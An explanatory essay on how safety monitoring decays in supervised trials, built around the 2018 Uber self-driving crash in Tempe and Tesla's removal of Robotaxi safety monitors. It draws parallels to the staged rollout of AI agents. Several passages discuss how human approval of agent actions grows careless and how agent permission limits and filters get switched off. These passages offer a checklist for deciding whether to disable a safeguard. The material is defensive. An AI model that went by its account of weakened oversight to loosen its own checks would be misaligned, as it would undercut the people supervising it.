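# How safety monitoring decays in supervised trials of automated vehicles and AI agents

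## The Tempe crash and what a supervised trial is

In a supervised trial, an unfinished automated system operates in the real world while people watch it and catch its mistakes. Developers of automated vehicles run such trials on public roads, and companies that build AI agents release their products in a broadly similar way. Safety depends on the people watching to stay attentive and on the organization to maintain its other safeguards. A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 left an unusually full public record of how both can fail.

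On the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo XC90 SUV that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was testing drove north along Mill Avenue, on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test route. An automated driving system, the hardware and software that drives the vehicle by itself while engaged, had been in control for about 19 minutes. One employee, the operator, sat in the driver's seat. A 49-year-old woman began pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. The system's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away. The operator had been looking down toward her phone. She looked up about one second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact. The car struck the woman at 39 mph and killed her, and the operator was unhurt.

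The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found from the car's data that the software never classified the woman as a pedestrian (*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, 2019). The software's label for her switched between vehicle, bicycle and "other". The software predicted an object's path partly from its past positions, but it discarded those positions whenever the label changed. Its prediction then defaulted to her standing still or traveling along the next lane. The design also did not account for pedestrians crossing a street away from a crosswalk. The system did not register her as fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact, and by then its design left the emergency to the operator.

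Uber knew that jaywalkers were a hazard. Its training course prepared operators for them, and operators told investigators that they had encountered jaywalkers during testing. The software could not anticipate a person crossing mid-block, so the company relied on the operator to compensate.

### The program in Tempe

The ride-hailing company Uber founded the Advanced Technologies Group in 2015 to develop automated vehicles. The group began with 40 employees and had more than 1,000 by the time of the crash, according to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*. The Tempe site existed to run the cars and produce data for improving the software. It had 40 test vehicles and 254 operators, or about six operators per car. One site manager oversaw 16 supervisors, whom the company called flight managers, and there were about 16 operators per supervisor. Ten teams covered the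 week in shifts that began as early as 5 a.m. and ended as late as 3:30 the next morning.

An operator's job was to watch the road and the system, keep both hands near the steering wheel and a foot over the brake, take control in an emergency, and record unusual events on a tablet. Some of the cars also carried passengers from the public until November 2017. The work was repetitive. Uber's fleet had driven the crash route about 50,000 times, and the operator in the crash had completed it 73 times in autonomous mode.

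She was a monitor, a person whose job is to watch an automated system and step in when it goes wrong. Software that does the same job is an automated monitor. A monitor is one kind of safeguard, meaning any layer, human or technical, that can stop an error from causing harm. The Tempe trial had others, at least on paper: the car's factory-fitted emergency braking, an inward-facing camera that let supervisors review an operator's behavior, and a written ban on using a phone at the wheel.

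Safeguards matter more in a trial than they do around a finished product, because errors are normal in a developmental system and finding them is much of the reason for testing it. The NTSB found that how dangerous such a system's limitations are depends on the redundancy around it. A flaw in classifying pedestrians that would only be logged in a trial with strong safeguards might kill someone in a trial with weaker ones.

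### What the NTSB does and what it found

Congress directs the NTSB, an independent federal agency, to investigate transportation accidents, determine their probable causes and recommend ways to prevent others. The NTSB does not assign fault because, it says, legal liability has no bearing on its mission of improving safety. Federal regulation describes its investigations as fact-finding proceedings with "no adverse parties", and a separate statute bars litigants from using any part of an NTSB accident report in a civil suit for damages. "Probable cause" in an NTSB report is therefore a finding about what would have to change to prevent similar accidents, not a judgment of guilt.

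The board adopted its Tempe report in November 2019, twenty months after the crash. The report ends with nineteen findings and six recommendations, addressed to the federal road safety regulator, the state of Arizona, the association of state motor vehicle administrators, and Uber. The underlying evidence is in a public docket, which holds separate factual reports on the automation, the vehicle, the video recordings and Uber's operations. It also includes attachments such as the interview with the operator, Uber's disciplinary policy and an outside consultant's review of the company's safety culture. The docket is often more useful than the final report for learning how a trial ran from day to day.

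Much of this evidence came from Uber. The company supplied the driving data, and the operations report came from a group of two, an NTSB investigator and Uber's head of system safety. Investigators had some independent checks. They compared Uber's driving data with recordings from Volvo's separate control modules and found the two consistent. They also examined streaming records that Tempe police had obtained from the providers of video apps on the operator's phone. Evidence that consists only of what the company remembered or chose to write down, such as the evidence about its supervisors' habits, deserves more caution.

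The board's statement of probable cause names the operator. She failed to monitor the road and the automated driving system because her personal phone distracted her throughout the trip. The board then listed three contributing factors at the company:

- inadequate procedures for assessing safety risk;
- ineffective oversight of vehicle operators;
- no adequate means of dealing with operators' automation complacency, the poorer watching that typically sets in when an automated system rarely fails.

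It attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture, meaning the values, attitudes and competencies that shape how an organization handles safety. Two other factors were outside the company. The pedestrian, whose blood contained methamphetamine, crossed outside a crosswalk, and Arizona's transportation department did too little to oversee automated vehicle testing.

The operator's lapse mattered, because the board found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. But that finding also shows how much the trial's safety had come to depend on where one person was looking. The operator did not set the trial up that way, so explaining it requires looking at decisions other people made in the months and years before the crash.

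### Organizational drift

Safety researchers use the term "organizational drift" for an organization's gradual move away from safe practice through small decisions that each look reasonable. Three especially influential accounts of drift differ on its cause.

In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Jens Rasmussen (1997) attributed the drift toward unsafe practice to the pressures of ordinary work. He pictured an organization moving within three boundaries, beyond which it fails economically, its workload becomes unacceptable, or its performance is no longer safe. Managers push away from the economic boundary by demanding efficiency, and workers push away from the workload boundary by finding easier ways to do the job. Rules never settle every detail, so people constantly try small variations, which Rasmussen compared to the random motion of molecules in a gas. Because of the two steady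 pressures, these variations don't average out, and practice moves toward the safety boundary, which nobody is pushing away from. In his account, safety campaigns can push back, but only while someone keeps up the effort.

Layers of protection make the migration harder to notice, because breaching one defense has no immediate visible effect while the others still hold. Each person's margin of safety depends on what people in other departments have done to their own defenses, which that person usually cannot see. Rasmussen concluded that layered defenses are likely to degenerate over time wherever pressure to cut costs dominates. He used the example of the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in Belgium, where each of the separate decisions about design, loading, scheduling and docking had made sense on its own.

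The sociologist Diane Vaughan looked instead at how people interpret evidence. She studied the Challenger disaster, the plainest example of drift. The space shuttle's booster rockets had rubber seals, called O-rings, to keep hot gas from escaping between segments, but the seals suffered damage in flight. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that engineers added a heat-resistant putty, the shuttle kept returning safely, and NASA came to regard the problem as an acceptable risk. In January 1986, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against launching below 53°F. Their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA. Challenger lifted off at 36°F and broke apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven people aboard.

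Vaughan found in the archives that NASA had consistently followed its own decision procedure, though she had expected to find managers who knowingly broke the rules. She called what had happened the normalization of deviance. *NASA Revisited* (Vaughan, 2006) describes how NASA accepted one anomaly in the O-rings, then more, until flying with damaged seals was routine. An audit that checked only whether staff had followed procedure could have passed the program.

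In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and struck the wing. Foam had been striking shuttles for years. Sheila Widnall, an aeronautics professor on the board that investigated, said at a public hearing that NASA seemed to have moved from requiring proof that a flight was safe to requiring proof that it was unsafe. Under that rule, every uneventful flight counted as evidence that the next would be safe, and the engineers with doubts didn't have the data to prove otherwise.

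A third account is "practical drift," the term Scott Snook used for the way people's actions slowly depart from written procedure. Snook, a US Army officer with a doctorate in organizational behavior, studied a 1994 incident in which two American fighters shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people.

The evidence for these theories comes mostly from disasters, which is an obvious weakness because once an accident has happened, almost any earlier compromise can look like a step toward it. The Columbia investigation partly corrects for this. It also examined technical problems that NASA had not normalized, in the same period and under the same institutional conditions, and for which NASA had halted launches until engineers fixed them. Drift is therefore a tendency that organizations sometimes resist. It also does not always require direct pressure at the moment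 of decision. When Vaughan testified to the Columbia board, she had found no sign that production pressure directly affected the decisions about that flight, though it had for Challenger.

Uber's drug testing fits Snook's description closely. Company policy required tests before employment, at random, on reasonable suspicion and after an accident, but the NTSB found that no one who started after May 2017 took a pre-employment test. The operator in the crash joined that June. She never took a drug test for the company, even after the crash, although her supervisor came to the scene. The board found no evidence that she was impaired and ruled out impairment as a factor. The lapse did no visible harm, and a lapse like that can last a long time.

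The trial's accident history would not have raised much alarm either. Between September 2016 and the crash, Uber's vehicles had 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode across all its sites. Another vehicle hit the test car in 33 of them, and a passerby vandalized it in two. The test car struck something in only two, hitting a bent post in one and a parked car in the other. A manager would have learned very little from this list about how well operators were watching the road.

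### Decayed protections and missing ones

Drift explains some, but not all, of what went wrong in Tempe. The NTSB report describes many protections that decayed, meaning they weakened or disappeared over time, and many others that nobody ever built.

Two of the decayed protections were large. Uber put two people in each test car until the autumn of 2017, then cut this to one. It also switched off the Volvo's factory-installed automatic emergency braking whenever the automated driving system was engaged, a deliberate engineering choice made for technical reasons. Pre-employment drug testing lapsed too, but without any recorded decision to end it. These cases show that decay need not be gradual.

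Uber had no formal safety plan and no manager whose sole job was to assess the risks of testing on public roads. It had no fatigue policy, only a February 2018 email reminding supervisors that tired operators could go home without penalty. Its software had never been able to anticipate jaywalking. Arizona had no process for reviewing a company's safety arrangements before testing began. Uber and Arizona had never met a higher standard in these areas, so these gaps were not the result of erosion.

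Uber said that managers spot-checked video from the inward-facing cameras, but infrequently and usually after someone had reported a possible violation. It kept records only of checks that found a violation, so nobody can now establish whether the checks became less frequent over time or were always rare. Without a dated record of an earlier, stronger practice, neither investigators nor the people running a trial can show that monitoring has decayed.

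An auditor can find decay by comparing a trial with its own past, such as how many people watched each vehicle six months ago, which automatic protections were on, and how often anyone reviewed the video. This comparison won't reveal that a protection never existed, because nothing has changed, so the auditor also needs an outside standard. The NTSB used the safety management system as its standard. This is an organization-wide procedure, long established in aviation, for setting safety policy, assessing risk, checking that controls work, and training staff.

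The repairs can also take different amounts of time. Uber resumed road testing in December 2018, nine months after the crash, with two people in every car and Volvo's emergency braking switched on. It expected to need four to five years to fully implement its new safety management system. The contrast is not exact, because Uber also created a safety department within those nine months. Still, a company that has lost a protection knows what it looked like and has some experience of running it.

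### AI agents and staged rollouts

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running commands, sending messages or changing files. In a staged rollout, a company releases an agent to wider groups of users, or gives it more freedom to act, in steps. This is much like a supervised trial, because the company doesn't yet know all the ways the agent can fail and relies on people to catch some of the failures. These monitors may be employees who review records of what agents have done, or users who answer approval prompts, which are requests to allow a specific action before it happens. Monitoring can fail in both ways here too. A user may read the first twenty prompts carefully and then approve the next two hundred with little thought, and a company may never have given anyone the authority to halt a release. One difference is that Uber hired, trained and paid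 its operators to watch, while the person approving an agent's commands is often a customer who is using the agent to free up time for something else.

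## Switching off an automatic safeguard

The Tempe car had two automatic systems that could brake for a pedestrian, Uber's automated driving system and Volvo's factory-installed emergency braking. Uber had restricted hard braking by its own software, and Volvo's system switched off whenever that software was driving. Engineers had a technical reason for each decision, but together the decisions left the operator as the only safeguard that could stop the car quickly.

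### The last 5.6 seconds

The NTSB published the car's log of what its computers detected and how they planned to respond. The main entries are below. Lidar is a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification of the pedestrian | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (lidar) | Stationary |
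| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary; partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

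Until 1.5 seconds before impact, the software kept predicting that the pedestrian would stay out of the car's path. Each time it gave her a new label, it discarded her earlier positions. When a label lasted, the software could use the positions recorded under that label, but it combined them with an assumption that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane.

The loss of her earlier positions also caused the software's only plan to avoid her to fail. At 1.5 seconds, the software classified her as an unknown, stationary object partly in the lane and planned to steer around her to the right. But she was walking from left to right, into the space the plan required. Within 0.3 seconds the maneuver was no longer possible, and the software registered an emergency.

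The car was already slowing by then for a right turn on its route, not in response to her. The software had planned this gradual slowdown 3.6 seconds before impact.

For the next second the software held back any emergency response. At 0.2 seconds before impact, it sounded an alert and started a plan to slow the car gently. The operator did not brake until 0.7 seconds after impact. Some accounts place the alert too early, including IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude Toward Safety*, which describes the system as alerting the operator while it was holding back the brakes. According to the NTSB, no alert came until that second was over, so an operator who was looking away had no cue to look up before then.

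### Uber's limits on emergency braking

Uber capped its software's braking at 0.71 g (1 g is the acceleration due to gravity), which takes about 16 mph off a car's speed every second. That is hard braking by everyday standards. In track tests for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Reality check* (2018), adaptive cruise control in four cars slowed for a stopped vehicle at only 0.2 to 0.3 g. But a Volvo S90 in the same tests braked at 1.1 g, and Tempe police calculated that the crash car could average 0.92 g on Mill Avenue, so Uber's cap allowed about three-quarters of the braking available on that road.

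Uber also limited jerk, which is how quickly braking builds up, to 5 meters per second cubed. At that rate, a car takes 1.4 seconds to reach a deceleration of 0.71 g.

The software registered an emergency when avoiding a collision would take more than either limit allowed. It then followed a fixed procedure:

1. It withheld braking for one second while it checked the hazard and calculated another path. This was action suppression. The operator could take over during that second, but the car gave no signal that it had begun.
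2. If the hazard was still there and braking within the limits could prevent a collision, the car braked as hard as the limits allowed.
3. If braking within the limits could not prevent a collision, the car sounded an alert and slowed gradually. It did not brake hard just to soften the impact.

This procedure had a serious flaw. An emergency by definition already needed more braking than the software could use, and a second later the car would be closer and need even more. The car would brake hard only if the person moved out of the way or the software found a way around. Otherwise, it would always reach the third step and brake only gently.

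The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of how much earlier braking would have slowed the car. When the emergency began, the car was about 73 feet from the point of impact. If it had started braking at once within Uber's limits, it would have reached that point at just over 30 mph, because the jerk limit made braking build up slowly. With the jerk limit Uber adopted after the crash, which was four times as high, it would have arrived at a little over 20 mph. By the time suppression ended, even the hardest braking the road allowed would have taken off only about 4 mph. Removing the one-second wait would therefore not have been enough without a higher jerk limit.

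### The case for suppression

Uber worried about false alarms, in which software detects a hazard that isn't there and makes the car brake or swerve violently. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, summarized in Urbanism Next's *Preliminary Report Highway HWY18MH010*, Uber said its aim was "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior."

False alarms were common in this kind of technology. When IIHS engineers drove a Tesla Model 3 for 180 miles, it slowed unexpectedly 12 times, and seven of those coincided with tree shadows on the road. The braking was too mild to be dangerous, but a senior IIHS engineer warned that harder braking could cause crashes in heavy traffic and that drivers may stop using a system they find erratic.

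Uber's software was much less mature than a production Tesla's. CityLab (2018) cites an internal report on one week in March 2017, when cars on one Tempe loop averaged 0.67 miles between human interventions. Hard braking made some of Uber's test drivers ill, according to Business Insider, and a manager who tried the route suspended driving on it until engineers fixed the problem. Other drivers were at risk too. In 25 of the earlier crashes in Uber's records, another vehicle ran into the back of the test car. The NTSB doesn't say how many followed unnecessary braking, but they show that a test car that stops without reason can get hit.

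In November 2018 Business Insider published an investigation based on internal Uber documents and interviews with seven current and former employees. According to the investigation, Uber's product team had sent engineers a document about a year earlier that set a target of no more than one "bad experience" per ride at a planned demonstration. Uber used that term for hard braking, jerking or anything else that might startle passengers. Two days later, several engineers announced by email that they were turning off the car's ability to brake or swerve hard on its own. They wrote that emergency maneuvers were risky if the operator did not take over in time and other drivers were not paying attention, so "it is better to suppress plans with emergency actions in online operation." A few weeks later they restored some of the ability to swerve but not the ability to brake hard.

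The timing doesn't prove that passenger comfort drove the decision, and the engineers' safety argument was a serious one. But it covered only unnecessary braking, such as for a shadow, which an operator who is slow to respond may fail to override. Such an operator may also fail to stop the car when it doesn't brake for a person. The email cited slow operators as a reason to distrust the software, yet made the operator the main protection against this second error, which was the deadlier one for pedestrians.

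The NTSB accepted that a brief pause might make technical sense in an unfinished system. It objected more strongly to combining the pause with not braking when a crash was unavoidable. False alarms are a weak reason not to brake at that point, because the software had already checked for a second whether the hazard was real.

### Why Volvo's system was off

The Volvo came with a collision-avoidance system called City Safety, which warned the driver of a likely collision and braked by itself if the driver did not respond. It could detect pedestrians, cyclists and large animals. At speeds up to 43 mph, it could prevent a collision with a pedestrian or make it less severe, slowing the car by as much as 28 mph. The test car was traveling at almost 45 mph when its radar first detected the pedestrian and at about 43 mph when the emergency began, so the crash was at the edge of the system's speed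 range.

The car's factory-installed City Safety system worked normally when a person was driving. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber used access from Volvo to switch off both the system's warning and its braking automatically when the operator engaged Uber's experimental software.

Both companies gave the same two reasons. Uber's radars and Volvo's used the same frequencies, so each system was likely to misread the other's signals. The car's brake module, which receives electronic braking commands, also had no way to rank two commands that arrived together, such as one for gentle braking from Uber's software and one for an emergency stop from Volvo's system.

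These were real engineering problems, and disabling the system broke no federal safety standard, because the law did not require cars to have it. The NTSB criticized Uber for disabling the system without replacing everything it did. The board found that Uber's software was in some respects worse at avoiding collisions than the disabled system.

### What Volvo's system might have done

Volvo simulated the crash with City Safety switched on, running 20 variations with different walking speeds and crossing angles, based on video from the car. In each one, the pedestrian walked in a straight line at a constant speed and the driver did nothing. The simulated system detected the danger from 164 feet away, warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact, and began to brake 1.4 seconds before impact.

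The car missed her in 17 of the 20 variations, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph.

In the simulation, Volvo's system started braking only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software registered an emergency. Earlier detection can explain only part of the difference in outcome, and the rest came from what each system did after detecting the danger.

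The simulation optimistically assumed that the sensors would work perfectly on a dark road. A Reuters story on the NTSB's findings, carried by Insurance Journal, reports the result without mentioning that assumption. The result of 17 out of 20 also does not mean an 85 percent chance of avoiding the crash, because the variations covered a range of possible movements and were not equally likely. Volvo also had an interest in showing that its product worked.

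A physical test eases the doubt about sensors. Thatcham Research, a British motor insurance research center, drove an XC90 of the same model year on a closed course at the crash speed toward a motorized dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. Thatcham ran the test in the dark, according to *Fatal Uber self-driving crash would have been avoided had Volvo XC90's safety systems been active* (2018), on the car news site paultan.org. Tests by Euro NCAP, Europe's car safety rating program, offer weaker support. A Volvo S90 with the same generation of equipment avoided a crossing adult at up to 37 mph, slower than the Tempe car was going.

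The article's headline is stronger than this evidence supports. In the article, David Zuby, the chief research officer at IIHS, says that Volvo's system "would have prevented or mitigated this crash," while the NTSB said only that it might have. Based on the tests, the system would very likely have made the impact much slower and could quite plausibly have prevented it.

Volvo's warning could also have helped. It would have sounded more than two seconds before Uber's alert did, and the simulation did not account for any response by the operator.

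### Solving the conflict

Uber fixed both technical problems before it returned to public roads. It moved its radars to a different frequency, where they still worked and no longer interfered with Volvo's. It also agreed with Volvo on which system would take priority in which circumstances when both called for braking. The *Vehicle Automation Report* notes that Uber had planned some technical and operational changes before the crash but doesn't specify them, so work on these fixes may have begun earlier. Because the incompatibility could be fixed, it was a reason to delay testing or to test more slowly.

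Uber's own software changed too. It began to keep an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object, to allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and to brake in emergencies even when braking could only soften the impact. Uber phased out action suppression, first shortening the delay and checking the effect. When Uber simulated the crash with a September 2018 version of the software, the car identified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. The result is encouraging, but engineers had revised the software with this crash in mind, so it is weak evidence of how the software would handle a different unusual hazard.

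Uber reported that removing suppression had not led to more hard braking for false alarms. But at the time it was testing only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at speeds up to 25 mph, and its cars in Tempe had driven at up to 45 mph. At 0.71 g, a car needs about 29 feet to stop from 25 mph and about 95 feet from 45 mph, not counting any delay before the brakes take hold. A slower car can therefore wait until an object is closer, and usually easier to identify, before it has to brake hard. The Pittsburgh result doesn't settle whether Uber could have safely removed suppression at Tempe speeds. It does suggest that Uber could always have driven slowly until it could trust the software to brake.

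### How safeguards combine

A simple calculation shows how much protection a trial can lose with one safeguard. The numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose a trial has three safeguards: the driving software, a separate emergency brake and an operator. Each one misses 1 hazard in 10. If the misses are independent, meaning that a miss by one safeguard makes a miss by the others no more likely, the chance that all three miss the same hazard is:

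1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/1,000

Now remove the emergency brake, and suppose that the operator's attention slips so that she misses 1 hazard in 3:

1/10 × 1/3 = 1/30

The trial now lets through about 33 times as many hazards. Losing the brake multiplies the number by ten, and the operator's decline multiplies it by about another 3.3. A manager who considered only the brake would have expected 1 in 100 hazards to get through.

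If the trial meets one serious hazard a week, switching off the brake raises the average failure rate from one every 19 years to about one every seven months. Even so, the first few months could easily pass without a failure, and a manager might take that as evidence that the brake was unnecessary.

Real safeguards are rarely independent, so the original figure of 1 in 1,000 is too optimistic. Some hazards are hard for every safeguard to catch. Suppose 1 hazard in 10 is hard to catch, and each safeguard misses half of these and 1 in 18 of the others. Each safeguard still misses 1 in 10 hazards overall, but all three miss the same hazard about 1 time in 80, and almost all of those failures involve the hard cases.

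Safeguards also affect one another. Better software can make operators watch less closely because they see fewer failures, an effect called automation complacency. In Tempe, the software also left the most urgent cases to the operator and gave her no warning when they began. Disabling City Safety removed a collision warning as well as automatic braking, so it weakened the operator as a safeguard too.

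Management decisions can weaken several safeguards at once. In November 2017, just after Uber had cut the crew of each car to one, the engineers sent their email about suppressing emergency maneuvers. Reviewers who considered the two changes separately could have approved both without noticing that each relied more heavily on the one person left in the car.

A separate safeguard is most valuable when it fails for different reasons than the main system. City Safety had its own sensors and its own way of recognizing pedestrians, so it did not share the flaw that made Uber's software lose track of the pedestrian. City Safety was therefore worth keeping even if Uber's software was better in most other respects.

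### Questions to answer before disabling a safeguard

AI agents have automatic safeguards too. A permission limit is a technical restriction on, for example, which files an agent can change or which accounts it can use. A filter is software that blocks an agent's inputs or outputs if they look dangerous. Both produce false alarms. A filter may block a harmless chemistry question, or a permission limit may stop an agent from installing a program it needs. Removing the safeguard may be reasonable, but it may take only a change to a settings file, which is a good reason to require written answers first.

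1. What does this safeguard catch that nothing else would? For City Safety, the answer included a person in the road whom Uber's software had misidentified. For an agent, the team should list the specific actions that the limit or filter blocks and run tests with it switched off to see which of them anything else stops.

2. Can we fix the conflict instead? Uber could change a radar frequency. A team whose filter blocks too much legitimate work may be able to narrow the rule, or grant an exception for one task, without turning off the whole filter.

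3. Does the replacement do the whole job? Uber's software could brake, but not as hard as Volvo's system and not to soften a crash. An automated monitor that reviews an agent's actions an hour later is a poor substitute for a permission limit if the agent can delete a database in seconds.

4. If a person is the replacement, how will they know to act, and how long will they have? In Tempe the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. An approval prompt can hold an agent's action until the user responds, which is a real advantage over a moving car. It helps only if the user can tell from the prompt what the action will do.

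5. Which other safeguards have we removed or weakened recently? The answer should cover changes by other teams. If one team widens an agent's permissions in the same month that another cuts the number of people reviewing its work, somebody needs to assess the two changes together.

6. How will we limit the harm while the safeguard is off? A car can drive more slowly or stay on a simpler route. An agent can work on a copy of the data, without access to the internet or the ability to send messages, until the team has evidence about how it behaves.

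7. Who approved this, and when does the approval expire? The record should name a person, a date and the work that would allow the safeguard to come back on. If that work isn't finished by the date, the default should be to restore the safeguard or pause the trial, so that keeping it off takes a new decision.

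## Reducing the number of people who watch

Until the autumn of 2017, each Uber test car carried two people. One sat in the driver's seat, watched the road and was ready to take control. The other, whom Uber called the event tagger, sat in the passenger seat, followed the car's path on a laptop and took notes for the engineers on odd software behavior or unusual events on the street. In September and October of that year, Uber gave both jobs to the person in the driver's seat.

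### One operator and a tablet

Uber's reason for switching from two operators per car to one was that a tablet had made note-taking easier. The tablet sat in the middle of the dashboard and let the operator record strange software behavior, problems with equipment inside the car, and things outside it, such as a stopped school bus. While the car was moving, the operator could record only events that took one or two touches. Uber told the NTSB that the switch was an operational decision that allowed it to run more test vehicles. With one person per car instead of two, the same staff can cover twice as many hours of driving.

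With the tablet, one person could do the event tagger's paperwork, but the event tagger had also watched the road, which the tablet could not do. The NTSB accepted that the tablet had simplified the work but still found that moving to one operator did harm in two ways. The change removed a safeguard, because a second person might notice a hazard and also reminds the operator of their job. It also gave the remaining operator more work and a new reason to look away from the road.

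On the night of the crash, the lost safeguard probably mattered more than the extra work. The operator told investigators that she had been using the tablet moments before the impact, but its data showed that she had last touched it about 19 minutes earlier, after the software disengaged and she took over for a few seconds. She didn't need to use it again during the trip, and her phone was streaming a television show in that time.

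A second person in the car might not have spotted the pedestrian in time to save her. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, and the NTSB calculated that full braking had to start within the next 1.9 seconds to stop the car in time. Before then, the event tagger, whose job involved looking at a laptop, would have had to see her, call out and get the operator to react. A second person would have been more useful earlier in the evening, since few people would stream a show at work with a colleague in the next seat. Uber also encouraged its operators to report one another's violations, but an operator working alone has nobody in the car to report them.

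Uber had switched this operator from training as an event tagger to the solo role on October 25, 2017, less than five months before the crash. When the company returned to public roads on December 20, 2018, it again put two people in every car, but with new roles. The person in the driver's seat now only watched and took over when necessary. The person in the passenger seat handled the tablet and was also explicitly required to watch the road and the system. Both trained in how to communicate with each other. The NTSB concluded that this arrangement, together with a new camera system that tracked the operator's attention, "begins to address" the failures of oversight. By then Uber was testing only on a short loop in Pittsburgh, so a second person per car cost it much less than it would have in Tempe.

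### Tesla's Robotaxi

Later services have faced the same decision with better software and with members of the public as passengers. Tesla began offering Robotaxi rides in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with safety monitors in the cars, and started removing the monitors on January 22, 2026. Bonk (2026) reported in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* that by August the whole Austin fleet appeared to be running without them.

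Tesla's public case for the change is based on mileage. In July 2026 its head of AI told investors that the cars had driven more than 380,000 miles without monitors and with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). Six weeks later the company put the total at more than one million (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*).

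Companies must report crashes of automated vehicles to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. In May 2026 Tesla released descriptions, which it had previously withheld, of the 17 crashes it had reported by then. Most involved inattentive human drivers who hit the Tesla from behind or sideswiped it, according to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows*. A monitor can do little about such crashes. But monitors also failed to prevent some of the Teslas' own mistakes. In September 2025 a car turned into a parking lot in Austin and hit a metal chain across the entrance at 6 mph, and eight months later another did the same in Dallas.

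The most recent count comes from a newsletter critical of Tesla. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) counts 43 Robotaxi crashes in NHTSA's data from July 2025 through September 2026, 19 with a monitor aboard and 24 without. The first crash without a monitor was in May 2026, so the 17 that Tesla described that month almost certainly all had one. There were then three a month through July, so Tesla's claim of "zero notable incidents" must leave out several crashes that it reported to the regulator. At least one crash without a monitor put somebody in the hospital, as did one with a monitor.

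Tesla's cars without monitors crashed less often per mile in August and September than before, although Motorhead describes a surge in monthly crashes, from three to nine in August and six in September. By the end of July, the cars had driven roughly 400,000 miles without monitors and had nine crashes, or about one every 45,000 miles. In August and September they drove about another 1.5 million miles and had 15 crashes, or about one every 100,000 miles. With so few crashes, the lower rate could be due to chance, but the figures give no sign that the cars were getting worse.

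The crash figures also do not show that removing monitors made Tesla's robotaxi service more dangerous. *By Tesla's own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse* (Gioino, 2026) reports 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles before Tesla began removing monitors, or one every 57,000 miles. Without monitors, the rate through September was about one every 80,000 miles. But the later cars had newer software, and Tesla kept monitors aboard on faster roads, so the lower rate could hide added risk from removing monitors.

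Gioino also compares the 14 crashes with Tesla's own estimate that an average driver has a minor collision every 229,000 miles, which would make the Robotaxis four times worse. This comparison is too harsh because the 14 include a stationary car that a bus struck and two cars that backed into objects at 1 or 2 mph, and many human drivers would never report bumps like those. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) relays a count of eight crashes in the first two months of service for Tesla's newer Cybercab, but the count comes without a mileage figure and so is little help in judging risk.

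Tesla's fleet has grown quickly. One outside tracker counted about 26 active cars across Austin, Dallas and Houston in June 2026. In October, NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) estimated the fleet at 1,000. The agency gave that estimate when it opened a file on a petition alleging that the cars speed in school zones. Opening the file commits the agency only to deciding whether to investigate.

### Crashes under remote driving

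People remain part of the system even when no monitor rides in the car. When a Robotaxi gets stuck, a Tesla employee elsewhere can take control and drive it, which is called remote driving. In remote assistance, a person elsewhere advises the vehicle but does not drive it.

Remote driving has caused crashes. In July 2025 a Robotaxi in Austin would not move forward, and its safety monitor asked for help. A remote driver took over, accelerated, turned left, and drove up a curb and into a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026 another monitor asked for help with navigation, and a remote driver hit a construction barricade at 9 mph. In May a car stopped on a dead-end street in Houston, and a remote driver trying to get it out drove onto a grassy slope and hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph. Motorhead counts five such crashes by the end of September 2026.

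These slow crashes don't show how risky remote driving is. Electrek points out that every remote intervention in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision, but that is because crash reports only cover collisions. Tesla does not publish how often its remote drivers take over, so nobody outside the company can calculate a crash rate. Motorhead found no crash under remote driving in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox, two other robotaxi companies. This is unsurprising for Waymo, which says it does not use remote driving.

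In both Austin crashes, a monitor was in the car while the remote driver controlled it, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*, so two people could have noticed the fence or the barricade. The monitor, having asked for help, may have assumed that the remote driver could see what was ahead. But the remote driver sees the street through cameras, with a delay, and can't feel the car move. A second person is a safeguard only if both people know which of them is watching for what, which is presumably why Uber added communication training when it went back to two people.

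### Waymo's remote assistance

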